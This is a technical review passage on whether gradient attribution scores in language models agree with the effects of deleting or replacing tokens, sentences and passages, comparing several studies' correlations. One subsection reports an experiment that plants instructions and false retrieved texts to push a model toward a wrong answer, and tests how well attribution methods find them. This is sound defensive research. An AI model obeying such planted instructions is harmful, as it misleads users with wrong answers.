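The effect of replacing a token depends on both the old token and the new one. If the answer is "1931", replacing that year in the context with "1874" introduces a competing answer, whereas replacing it with "green" mainly removes the right one. To first order, the effects of two replacements $x'$ and $x''$ differ by $g \cdot (x'' - x')$, which does not contain the original token's embedding. This difference may be small compared with the whole effect of a token that matters a lot, but it can determine the ranking of tokens that hardly matter.

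Jin and colleagues replaced the same tokens twice with different random tokens, and the two sets of effects had a rank correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71. This limits how well any score can do if it takes no account of which replacement the experimenter used. Suppose that each measured effect is the sum of a stable part and random noise, and that two measurements have a correlation of $r$. A score that knew the stable part exactly would have the following correlation with the average of $n$ measurements:

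$$\sqrt{\frac{n r}{1 + (n-1) r}}$$

With $r = 0.65$, the ceiling is 0.81 for one replacement, 0.89 for the average of two and 0.97 for the average of ten. Jin and colleagues use this formula for two replacements and call it a heuristic, because it treats the two replacements as equivalent measurements and was designed for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. A correlation of 0.6 with a single replacement may therefore be closer to the ceiling than it looks. The estimate $g \cdot (x - x')$ could exceed the ceiling, because it uses the embedding of the actual replacement.

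Deleting a span involves no random choice, so repeating it should give the same result. But Liu and colleagues got slightly different values when they reused stored intermediate results to save computation, which would change nothing in exact arithmetic. They attribute the difference to rounding. Rounding can change the order of spans whose effects are nearly zero, but it can't hide a large effect.

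### Measures of agreement

Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of span $i$, and let $n$ be the number of spans. Without ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The Kendall correlation is the number of pairs of spans that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number that they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Kendall and Spearman correlations both range from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Spearman penalises large differences in a span's rank more heavily, because it squares them. Neither accounts for the size of the effects, so the order of two irrelevant spans counts as much as the order of two important ones.

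Other measures concentrate on the spans that matter:

- **Top-$k$ overlap** is the share of the $k$ most influential spans that are also among the $k$ highest-scoring ones. It ignores the order within each group.
- **Average precision on outlying spans** is the measure that Liu and colleagues use. A statistical test first picks out the spans with unusually large removal effects. For each of these, one takes the share of outlying spans among all the spans ranked at or above it, and then averages the shares. If two spans are outlying and a score ranks them first and fourth, the result is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. This rewards putting every outlying span near the top. If an answer depends equally on most of the context, no span may stand out, and the measure has nothing to assess.
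- **The top-$k$ log-probability drop**, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, is the fall in the log-probability of the response after removing the $k$ highest-scoring spans together. It rewards finding a set of spans with a large joint effect.
- **The linear datamodeling score**, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues adopt from research on training data, removes many random sets of spans. For each set, it adds up the scores of the spans that remain. The result is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. It rewards scores that predict joint effects by addition, so their sizes matter as well as their order.

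Suppose five spans have removal effects of 2.0, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, so only the first span matters much. Two scores assign these same five values to the spans in different orders. One ranks the first span first but reverses the order of the other four. The other swaps the first two spans and gets the rest right.

| Measure | Right first span, others reversed | First two spans swapped |
|---|---|---|
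| Spearman correlation | 0 | 0.9 |
| Kendall correlation | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average precision on the outlying span | 1 | 0.5 |
| Log-probability drop, top span removed | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Linear datamodeling score | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the values | 1.00 | −0.21 |

The first score is better for someone who checks only the top span, but both rank correlations strongly favour the second. Top-2 overlap also favours the second score, because it counts two spans when only one is important. Choosing $k$ for top-$k$ overlap therefore requires some idea of how many spans matter.

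The linear datamodeling score hardly separates the two. The value in the table is calculated over all 32 combinations of present and absent spans, assuming that the spans' effects add up exactly. Because the measure ranks these combinations, differences of a few hundredths between them still affect the result, much as they do in the Spearman correlation. The Pearson correlation separates the two clearly, but it falls if saturation shrinks some scores more than others, even when the order is still right.

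The problem gets worse as the context grows. If one span out of $n$ matters, and a score ranks it first but orders the others at random, the expected Spearman correlation is $3/(n+1)$. This is 0.5 for five spans and 0.07 for 41, the average number of sentences per question in the HotpotQA sample that Liu and colleagues used. Including a larger share of relevant spans can raise the correlation. Jin and colleagues scored 12 tokens per prompt and acknowledge that relevant ones were over-represented.

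### Is rank correlation a fair test?

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* that researchers should stop using rank correlation to judge attention-based explanations. Earlier work had found that attention weights in LSTMs correlated weakly with gradient-times-input and leave-one-out scores, and had taken this as evidence that attention does not explain a model's output. Neely and colleagues compared attention with five newer methods, including integrated gradients but not gradient-times-input, on five text classification datasets.

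Neely and colleagues found that the newer methods also disagreed with one another. In DistilBERT, a small transformer, the average Kendall correlation was below 0.3 for every pair of methods, except for two pairs in which one method builds on the other. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.18. They argue that if the established methods don't agree with one another, it makes little sense to require attention to agree with them.

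They also object that similar explanations can have very different rankings. For one film review sentence, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation between the methods was 0.01. Finally, they doubt that one ideal ranking exists. If two words together create a contradiction, it is unclear which should rank higher. They recommend trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations fit their intuition for the task.

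Much of this criticism does not apply to a score offered explicitly as a substitute for removal. The removal effect is then a measured quantity that the score is supposed to predict, rather than another, equally valid explanation. Liu and colleagues take the leave-one-out scores of a large model as the target and judge methods that need less compute by how well they recover those scores. Disagreement between integrated gradients and attention is irrelevant for this purpose. Human intuition is also a poor test, because a model's output can depend on words that seem superfluous to a reader.

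The example of "technically" is a reason to prefer measures that focus on the top of the list, not a reason to avoid comparing rankings. There may also be no single ideal ranking, because different kinds of removal can rank spans differently. If gradient-times-input disagrees with deletion, the slope may poorly predict the effect of blank-out, or blank-out itself may differ from deletion. Running both removals on the same spans would distinguish these explanations and requires one more forward pass per span.

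## How well do the rankings match for single tokens?

A gradient score is simplest to test on a single token, because the test needs no rule for combining scores across a span. Researchers remove or replace the token, run the model again, and compare the change in output with the token's score. The two agreed fairly closely in older, recurrent classifiers but agree only weakly in the current decoders that researchers have tested. The correlation also depends heavily on which tokens they chose to compare.

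### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with a gradient score and with leave-one-out. They also measured how well the gradient score and leave-one-out agreed. Most of their models were LSTMs that read the text in both directions, followed by one attention layer that combined the LSTM's output vectors into one. They trained the models on twelve tasks, such as rating film reviews, telling acute from chronic anemia in hospital discharge summaries, and answering questions about news articles.

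For leave-one-out, Jain and Wallace deleted each word in turn and measured how much the output probabilities changed, ignoring direction. For the gradient score, they followed Denil and colleagues in using the absolute slope of the output with respect to each word's indicator. This is the absolute value of gradient-times-input, except that Jain and Wallace treated the attention weights as constants.

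Across the twelve tasks, attention had an average Kendall correlation of 0.29 with leave-one-out and 0.32 with the gradient score. The paper gives the correlation between the gradient score and leave-one-out only relative to these figures. On average, it was more than 0.2 higher than the first and about 0.25 higher than the second. That puts it at roughly 0.5 to 0.6, so the gradient score and leave-one-out put at least three quarters of all word pairs in the same order. SNLI was the only task where the gradient score had no clear advantage over attention.

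A Kendall correlation is usually smaller than the Spearman correlation for the same data. If two scores are jointly normal, a Kendall correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.69. Most later studies report Spearman correlations, so their values are not directly comparable with Kendall correlations.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that many irrelevant words could add noise and lower the correlations. But they argued that such noise should also affect the agreement between the gradient score and leave-one-out, which was still fairly high.

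The design of these models favoured the gradient score because they had no layer normalisation and only one attention layer, which the gradient bypassed. Results for transformers were less favourable. Madsen and colleagues found that gradient-times-input beat chance in RoBERTa on film reviews only when they ignored its sign. In BERT, You and colleagues also held the attention weights constant, but the correlation with single-token effects was only 0.26 on long reviews, half as high as on short ones.

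*Reading Why* (Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak, 2026) tested a small transformer that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The model has no softmax, layer normalisation or the usual activation functions. Removing the word that gradient-times-input ranked first changed the answer in 43% of sentence pairs. Removing a single word could change the answer in 53% of pairs, so gradient-times-input found such a word in about four fifths of those, though leave-one-out did better.

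This is a good result for a gradient score, and the missing components may be part of the reason. But a model that ignores word order also reached 43% with its own scores, so the task may depend little on the interactions between words that make gradients unreliable.

### Replacing tokens in short retrieval prompts

Jin and colleagues tested gradient-times-input directly on decoders, using three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They report the gradient result only for their artificial prompts, which have about 130 or 260 tokens. Each prompt contains background prose and records such as "river: M", and asks for the letter that belongs to one key. In a harder version, the key leads to a word that leads to a letter. In another, each key appears twice with different letters, and the model has to return the first one.

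They scored 12 tokens per prompt: the words in the records that lead to the answer, up to six words from other records, and some filler words. They replaced each token with a random one of the same kind, such as a letter with an unused letter. They measured a token's effect as the absolute change in the difference between two logits, averaged over two replacements. This table shows the range of Spearman correlations with these effects across seven sets of prompts.

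| Score | Correlation with replacement effects |
|---|---|
| Marking the tokens of the relevant records | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| RIFT (the strongest single attention route) | 0.52 to 0.63 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Attention rollout | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| Closeness to the end of the prompt | −0.15 to 0.12 |

Unlike the attention scores, gradient-times-input depends on which answer is being explained. It still did much worse than RIFT, and its best result was about the same as that of attention rollout, which mostly reflects position.

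Noise in the replacements explains little of this, because it still allows a correlation of about 0.9.

A mismatch of signs could explain more. The effects are absolute values, but Jin and colleagues do not say whether they also took the absolute value of gradient-times-input. Suppose six tokens have signed effects of 3.0, −2.0, 1.0, −0.5, 0.1 and 0. A score that matched these numbers exactly would have a Spearman correlation of only 0.26 with their absolute values, mainly because the token with an effect of −2.0 would rank last instead of second.

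In these experiments, RIFT scores, which are never negative, predict the absolute effects better than the signed ones. Across all nine sets of prompts, including the two with Wikipedia paragraphs, their correlation was 0.29 to 0.47 with signed effects and 0.52 to 0.68 with absolute effects. If the gradient scores kept their signs, the range of 0.18 to 0.33 may understate how well their absolute values would have done.

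The zero baseline could also lower the correlation, because the experiment replaced tokens with other letters or words, not with zero embeddings. The embeddings of two letters may share a large component, which adds to the plain score but would cancel out if the replacement's embedding were the baseline. That baseline would have tested the gradient more fairly.

### How the choice of tokens affects the correlation

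Suppose that only $k$ of $n$ tokens matter. A score ranks these $k$ tokens above the others, but the order within each group is random. The expected Spearman correlation with the true effects is then

$$\frac{3k(n-k)}{n^2-1}$$

This value is highest, at about 0.75, when half the tokens matter. With a single important token, it falls to $3/(n+1)$. The choice of tokens alone can therefore make a correlation high or low.

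In Jin and colleagues' simpler prompts, two of the 12 tokens, a key and a letter, come from the relevant record, so the formula gives 0.42. Gradient-times-input stayed below 0.42, so it probably ranked some irrelevant tokens above the relevant ones in many prompts, unless the mismatch of signs lowered its figures.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) found higher correlations, but for integrated gradients and with a different choice of tokens. They studied how a model's reasoning about a moral dilemma changes when the user suggests that the author of the story is in the wrong. They held the response fixed and trained a small network to edit the model's internal vectors halfway through its layers, with one edit at each position. The edits were meant to make the next-token probabilities with the suggestion match those without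 it, or the reverse.

The researchers then used integrated gradients, with 16 steps between no edits and full edits, to divide the credit for the improved match among the edits. To check an edit's score, they switched off that edit alone and measured how much worse the match became.

The test covered ten edits per response: the five with the largest absolute scores and five chosen at random. The median Spearman correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Edit length also predicted the effect fairly well, with median correlations of 0.36 and 0.53.

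Choosing the edits this way favours a high correlation. If the five top-scoring edits all had positive scores and larger effects than the five random ones, the formula would give 0.76 even with a random order within each group. The medians therefore do not show that integrated gradients ordered the five strongest edits correctly.

The correlation was lower when Im and colleagues included every position, which they did for ten responses per model. They suspect that noise has more influence in this case because most positions have scores near zero. If five positions out of 1,000 are important, the formula gives an expected correlation of 0.015 for a score that ranks those five first and orders the rest at random. A score can therefore find every important token and still have a low correlation over all tokens.

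Im and colleagues also tried a single gradient instead of an average over 16 steps, and the medians fell to 0.18 and 0.16. They multiplied each edit by a modified gradient that treats normalisation factors as constants and halves the signal where the feedforward blocks multiply two vectors. But they computed this gradient with all the edits switched off, whereas the test switches off one edit and leaves the others on. They did not test the gradient with all the edits on, which would be the counterpart of gradient-times-input.

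Integrated gradients is also easier to apply well here than with input embeddings. The edits are added to existing vectors, so the path from no edits to full edits need not pass near a zero vector, where normalisation can make the output change abruptly.

This experiment scores the vectors at each position in a middle layer of the model, not the words of the input. In Gemma, 29.5% of the four-space indents scored in the top 5% of positions in their response. By that layer, the vector at an indent can contain information from any earlier text, so a high score does not mean that the answer depends on the indent itself.

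### Tests that remove many tokens at once

Another way to test token scores is to remove tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. Zhao and Shan use two versions of this test, with scores between 0 and 1. The sufficiency version keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, sets the embeddings of the other tokens to zero, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. If the scores are good, the change should be small. The comprehensiveness version instead removes each token with a probability equal to its score, so if the scores are good, the change should be large.

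Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this test. A method that gives higher scores on average keeps more words, which helps preserve the prediction even if the scores are meaningless. On IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average, while a score they call Input×Gradient kept 19. The random scores did better on sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.086.

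Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the tokens. It raises all the scores for a text to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$. For example, the scores 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 have an average of 0.25. Raising them to the power 0.276 gives 0.94, 0.53, 0.53 and 0, with an average of 0.5. The order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

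With this correction, Input×Gradient did better than random scores on sufficiency. Averaged over five datasets, it scored 0.50 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.43 for random scores, and 0.47 in Mistral-7B, compared with 0.37. In Llama-3.1-70B, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.51. On the example dataset with plotted curves, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the tokens.

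The comprehensiveness results were less favourable. Input×Gradient clearly beat random scores in only one of the two smaller models, with 0.88 against 0.78. It scored 0.49 against 0.50 in the other, and 0.37 against 0.38 in the 70B model. Removing the tokens that Input×Gradient ranked highly therefore often changed the prediction no more than removing random tokens.

It is unclear whether Input×Gradient here is the signed dot product. The test requires scores between 0 and 1, and Huang and Chan do not explain how they reduced the products of embedding and gradient to one such number per token. All six averages for Input×Gradient were within 0.013 of those for "Saliency", a score based on the gradient alone. This would be expected if they had taken the length of the entry-by-entry product, which has no sign. The results are therefore only weak evidence about gradient-times-input as a signed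 sum.

They also ran an ordinary deletion test, removing 5% of the tokens at a time from the highest score downward and recording how often the predicted label changed. A larger area under the curve means that the score found tokens whose removal changes the label. Here are the areas for two of the three datasets, IMDb and BoolQ:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B, IMDb | Llama-3.1-8B, BoolQ | Mistral-7B, IMDb | Mistral-7B, BoolQ |
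|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.177 | 0.229 | 0.189 | 0.234 |
| Saliency | 0.168 | 0.296 | 0.190 | 0.306 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.193 | 0.296 | 0.195 | 0.302 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.257 | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.278 |

Input×Gradient was among the best methods on BoolQ but hardly better than random on IMDb, where attention did much better. Part of the reason could be that a film review often repeats its verdict, while a passage may answer a yes/no question in only one place. But repetition should also have hurt the attention score on IMDb, so it can't be the whole explanation. How well gradient scores do on one task is a poor guide to how well they will do on another.

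Both tests measure joint effects, so neither shows how well the scores match the effects of removing one token at a time.

### Why averages can agree when single rankings do not

Gradients and removal effects can agree closely when measured over many prompts. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) studied why tokens near the start and end of a prompt tend to have more influence than those in the middle. They measured influence in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using 256-token prompts from a collection of educational web pages.

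Their gradient score is a gradient norm, not gradient-times-input. They took the length of the gradient of the predicted token's probability at each position, averaged it over all the prompts, and scaled the resulting profile to sum to 1. They made a second profile of blank-out effects by setting one embedding at a time to zero and recording the absolute change in the predicted token's logit.

To compare two profiles, they measured how far influence would have to move along the prompt to turn one profile into the other, as a share of the prompt's length. The distance between the gradient and blank-out profiles averaged 0.06, or about 15 positions in a 256-token prompt, and ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 across the models. The distance between attention rollout without the residual stream and the blank-out profile averaged 0.64.

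This agreement does not imply that gradient norms rank the tokens correctly in any particular prompt. Suppose that in one prompt, blanking out the first of two tokens has an effect of 4 and blanking out the second has no effect, but their gradient norms are 0 and 4. In another prompt, the effects are 0 and 4 and the gradient norms are 4 and 0. Averaged over the two prompts, the effects and the norms are both 2 for each token, so they match perfectly even though the norms rank the tokens in the wrong order in each prompt.

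In real text, both measures depend partly on position and partly on the words that happen to be there. Averaging removes most of the second part. Let the gradient score at position $j$ be $m_j + u_j$ and the blank-out effect $m_j + v_j$. The position component $m_j$ is the same in every prompt and has variance $\tau^2$ across positions. The components $u_j$ and $v_j$ depend on the words, are independent of each other, and have variance $\sigma^2$. The correlation between the two measures is

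$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} \ \text{ in one prompt}, \qquad \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/N} \ \text{ after averaging } N \text{ prompts}$$

In this model, the two measures are correlated only through position. If $\sigma$ is three times as large as $\tau$, their correlation is 0.10 in a single prompt and 0.99 after averaging over 1,000 prompts.

The distance measure is also insensitive to small shifts in position. Moving all the influence from one token to its neighbour changes the distance by only 0.004 in a prompt of 256 tokens. If a gradient score assigned "in" the influence that belongs to "1931" in the phrase "opened in 1931", the profile would hardly change, but the top-ranked token would be wrong.

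A common position component is easy to find in ordinary text. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* reports that the gradient norm falls with distance from the predicted token, roughly in proportion to the distance raised to a power between −1/2 and −2/3. But in the retrieval prompts of Jin and colleagues, the relevant record can be almost anywhere. Across their nine sets of prompts, closeness to the answer correlated only weakly with the replacement effects (−0.19 to 0.12). An accurate position profile would therefore help little in finding the tokens that matter in those prompts.

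Gradient scores also contain information about particular words. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* removes the average effect of position before comparing scores from different models. For the same document, the scores from two models still had an average rank correlation of 0.63 for the gradient norm and 0.48 for gradient-times-input. Across different documents, the correlation with the consensus of the other models was only about 0.03. However, agreement between models doesn't establish that the scores are accurate. Each score is also an average over many predicted tokens in the document, which smooths out some of the noise that affects the score for a single answer.

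## How well do the rankings match for sentences, paragraphs and documents?

Users mostly want scores for whole spans, but direct evidence is scarcer for spans than for single tokens. In one experiment that compared scores with the effect of deleting sentences, summed gradient-times-input did worse than the gradient norm. Several other experiments on sentences and passages tested only the norm, or measured something other than agreement with removal. All the gradient results come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters.

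### Deleting sentences and paragraphs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared *ContextCite* with other methods, including gradient-times-input, using sentences as spans. For gradient-times-input, they took the dot product of embeddings and gradients over each sentence, which equals the signed sum of its token scores. The target was the log-probability of one sentence of the response. They measured how far this log-probability dropped after they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and they also measured the linear datamodeling score.

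The models were Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. The contexts included web passages from MS MARCO, which averaged 36 sentences, and whole Wikipedia articles from TyDi QA, which averaged 166 sentences. Gradient-times-input was less effective than the l1 gradient norm (the sum of the absolute gradient entries). Both did worse than ContextCite, even when ContextCite ran the model on only 32 randomly shortened contexts.

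The drop in log-probability after deleting only the top-ranked sentence comes closest to a test of rank agreement. Leave-one-out always does best on this measure, because it ranks first the sentence whose deletion lowers the log-probability most. A method with a smaller average drop must have ranked a different sentence first in some examples. The drop after three or five deletions also depends on how the sentences interact. The linear datamodeling score uses contexts with many sentences missing, far from the input where the gradient is exact.

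Multiplying by the embedding made the ranking worse, even though this step is meant to turn a slope into an estimated effect. The sign of the score may be one reason. A wrong sign sends an important sentence to the bottom of the list, while a correct one adds little information because few sentences are likely to count strongly against a response that the model chose itself.

Layer normalisation could also be responsible. Gradient-times-input uses only the part of the gradient along the embedding, and layer normalisation suppresses some of that part. The gradient norm still includes the rest of the gradient. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

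In *AttriBoT*, Liu and colleagues compared gradient norms with exact leave-one-out scores, but they did not test gradient-times-input. Their main model was Llama 3.1 70B, and they used about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The spans were sentences for HotpotQA (an average of 41 per question) and SQuAD 2.0 (an average of 50). For QASPER, which asks about research papers, the spans were paragraphs, and the papers averaged 38 paragraphs and about 4,100 tokens.

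Liu and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the spans with unusually large removal effects. On every dataset, at least one of their own shortcuts for leave-one-out was more accurate than the gradient norm and used no more compute. The same was true with Qwen 2.5 72B. The accuracy of attention weights varied more between models, with an average precision about ten points higher for Qwen than for Llama.

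*MIRAGE* (2024), by Qi and colleagues, uses gradient saliency to attribute answers to retrieved documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it as extending a machine translation method that compares a model's predictions with and without context. Removing the whole context shows whether an answer depends on it, but doesn't measure the effect of removing each document, so it can't show whether the documents are ranked correctly.

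### Finding planted passages

In *TracLLM*, Wang and colleagues tested whether attribution methods could find text that an attacker had planted. In one experiment, they inserted the same instruction at five random places in a long document, such as a story or a meeting transcript. The instruction told the model to give a particular wrong answer. They divided the document into 100-word passages and took the five that each method scored highest. In a second experiment, the context was 50 retrieved texts, and the attacker had written five texts supporting a wrong answer.

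Their gradient score was the l1 norm, summed over each passage. The table shows the share of the selected texts that an attacker had planted or altered, for Llama-3.1-8B. The method in the last row gives the model one passage at a time and measures the probability of the response.

| Method | Instructions, MuSiQue | Instructions, NarrativeQA | Instructions, QMSum | False texts, NQ | False texts, HotpotQA | False texts, MS MARCO |
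|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 6% | 5% | 8% | 11% | 33% | 13% |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 21% | 19% | 24% | 27% | 34% |
| Each passage alone | 94% | 95% | 98% | 87% | 77% | 75% |

The gradient norm did little better than chance on most of these datasets. The long documents averaged between 10,600 and 18,400 words, or 106 to 184 passages. About six passages per document contained some of the planted text, because an instruction can run from one passage into the next. Random picks would be right about 3% to 6% of the time. With five false texts among 50, random picks would be right 10% of the time.

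However, finding planted text is a different task from matching removal effects. Leave-one-out also did badly, because deleting one copy of an instruction leaves four others. A score that agreed perfectly with leave-one-out would have missed the same passages. With GLM-4-9B, 32% to 42% of the gradient norm's picks were correct, against 24% to 31% for leave-one-out, so its picks must have differed from those of the removal experiment it is supposed to approximate. With Qwen-2-7B, the gradient norm did worse than leave-one-out, at 8% to 12% against 25% to 36%.

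Wang and colleagues suspect that gradients become noisy in long contexts. Redundancy is another possible explanation, because five copies of an instruction can saturate the answer and shrink the gradient at every copy. Differences in passage length explain little here, since all the passages in the long documents had 100 words. Testing a single copy in contexts of different lengths would help separate noise from redundancy.

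### A needle in a haystack

*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind. Each prompt began with general instructions and ended with a question. Between them was a long stretch of irrelevant text with a short message hidden in it. In the paper's example, the message gives "Yin" as the password to the zone of Hagazin, and the question asks for the password. Because the names are invented, the model is unlikely to have learned the answer in training.

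They first checked that the model answered correctly. They then scored every token, with the message at depths from 10% to 90% of the context. Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of the total score that falls on the instructions, the message and the question. They consider 100% perfect, meaning that none of the score falls on the irrelevant text.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven existing methods, including the gradient norm, gradient-times-input and attention rollout. AT2 learns from removal experiments how much weight to give each attention head. AtMan changes the attention paid to a token and observes how the output changes. TokenSHAP estimates a token's average contribution by running the model on many subsets of the tokens. TDD converts the model's internal vectors into predictions over its vocabulary and tracks how each token shifts those predictions.

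The table gives the hit ratios for the two gradient scores when the answer is a single token. "Equal scores" is the hit ratio when every token gets the same score. The last column, calculated from the others, is the average gradient-times-input score of a relevant token divided by that of an irrelevant one.

| Model and context length | Equal scores | Gradient norm | Gradient-times-input | Relevant token ÷ irrelevant token |
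|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | 7.5% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | 7.2% | 10.2% | 13.6% | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 1,000 tokens | 8.2% | 9.4% | 10.3% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 10,000 tokens | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 |

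In Mistral-7B, gradient-times-input put 86% of its total on irrelevant text at 1,000 tokens and 98% at 10,000. For answers of several tokens, its hit ratio at 1,000 tokens was only about 9% in all three models, barely above the result for equal scores. The other methods also got worse with length. AT2, the best of the existing methods at 1,000 tokens, fell from 20% to 6% in Mistral-7B.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that misattribution grows with the length of the input. This is true of the total, but it does not follow that the ranking gets worse. Suppose that $m$ of the $n$ tokens are relevant and that their average score is $r$ times that of the others. The hit ratio is then

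$$\frac{rm}{rm + (n - m)}$$

With $r = 2$ and 75 relevant tokens, the relevant tokens' share of the total score falls from 14% at 1,000 tokens to 1.5% at 10,000, only because there is more irrelevant text. In Llama-2-7B, the relative score of relevant tokens also fell with length. In the other two models, it was higher at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000, though it dipped in between.

A ratio of about two is still small, because the password determines the answer and the irrelevant text should have almost no bearing on it. Removing each one would probably show a much larger difference, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure removal effects. They assumed that the irrelevant text had no effect because of how they built the prompts.

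The hit ratio can also be low for an accurate method. If deleting the message lowers the log-probability by 5, and deleting each of 1,000 irrelevant tokens moves it up or down by 0.01, the irrelevant text accounts for two thirds of the total absolute effect, but the message still ranks far above everything else. TokenSHAP, which is based on actual removals, put 82% of its total on irrelevant text in Llama-2-7B at 1,000 tokens, although sampling noise could explain part of that.

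The paper does not specify how the researchers handled negative scores. If they used absolute values, small errors on irrelevant tokens would add up instead of cancelling. The hit ratio also combines the message with the instructions and the question, so readers cannot tell how much of the score fell on the message.

### Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens

A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues depends on how the tokens are ranked, not on their share of the total score. They removed tokens from long question-answering prompts, starting with the lowest scores, and measured how often the model still answered correctly. They used newer models, including two Qwen3 models. When scores are equal, the order of removal is arbitrary. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

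| Tokens removed | Equal scores | Gradient norm | Gradient-times-input | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 82.1% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 79.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 56.0% |
| 95% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 9.8% | 36.2% |
| 97% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.8% | 9.5% |

Using gradient-times-input to discard half of the tokens barely reduced accuracy, whereas removing an arbitrary 10% reduced it by more than 20 points. The score therefore identifies irrelevant tokens fairly well, despite the low hit ratios. It was much worse at identifying the few tokens that matter most. When only 5% of the tokens remained, accuracy was more than three times as high with AT2 as with gradient-times-input. The results for Qwen3-8B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model followed the same pattern.

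The two gradient scores were within one percentage point of each other in all 15 comparisons. This suggests that the researchers ranked tokens by the absolute value of the gradient-times-input score. Signed scores would probably have given a different result, because removing the lowest scores first would remove tokens with large negative scores early. The test also measures the effect of removing tokens together, not of removing each one alone.

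Zhang and colleagues propose their own method, attention bias optimization. It adds an adjustable number to the attention each token receives and searches for the numbers that make the answer most probable. The idea came from prompts in which three messages gave contradictory passwords and the model usually followed the first. Increasing the attention to the second message raised the probability of its password from about 14% to about 40%. The method reached hit ratios of 39% to 45% at 1,000 tokens, but even these fell to about 15% at 10,000. In the pruning test on Qwen3-14B, it kept accuracy at 51% with only 5% of the tokens left.

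### Does grouping tokens into spans help?

Adding up token scores can correct some errors. If "in" gets the score that belongs to "1931" in the same sentence, the ranking of tokens is wrong but the sentence's total is still right. Independent random errors also partly cancel.

Whether this improves the ranking depends on how the influence is spread within the span. Suppose a context of 1,000 tokens has 40 sentences of 25 tokens each, and each token's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The error of a sentence's summed score then has a standard deviation of $0.2 \times \sqrt{25} = 1$.

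If every token in the relevant sentence contributes 0.1, no single token stands out from the noise. But the sentence's total of 2.5 is 2.5 standard deviations above zero, while the largest error among the other 39 sentences averages about 2.1 standard deviations, so the relevant sentence will rank first more than half the time.

Now suppose that one token, such as a year or a password, contributes 1.0 and the rest of its sentence contributes nothing. The token's score is five standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 1,000 random errors averages only about 3.2 standard deviations, so the token usually ranks first. The sentence's score is only one standard deviation above zero, because it includes the noise of 24 unimportant tokens, so the sentence usually ranks below some irrelevant one.

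Errors with the same sign add up instead of cancelling. If each token's score is 0.02 too high, a 200-token document's total is 4 too high and a 400-token document's total is 8 too high, so the longer document gains an advantage of 4 from its length alone. Documents of equal length would have the same error, so their order would not change. Summing absolute values similarly favours long spans.

Adding up token scores over a span cannot correct errors caused by saturation. If the model is already nearly certain of the answer, the scores of all the tokens that state the relevant fact may shrink together, which makes their sum shrink too.

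The errors that Zhang and colleagues describe could partly cancel when sentences are compared. In an example from AT2, much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of", and they report the same tendency in existing methods generally. Every sentence contains such tokens, so if sentences of similar length receive similar amounts of misplaced score, their ranking may be more accurate than the token scores suggest. The experiment scored only tokens, so it did not test this.

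### Do removal effects add up?

Summing token scores makes most sense if the effects of removing each part of a span add up to the effect of removing the whole span. Using Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a paragraph and the summed effects of removing its sentences.

This result compares removal effects with other removal effects, so it is not evidence that gradients predict removal effects. It does suggest that if a gradient score were accurate for every sentence in these contexts, the sum of its sentence scores would be nearly accurate for each paragraph. However, a score can be accurate for a paragraph and still be wrong about which sentence matters.

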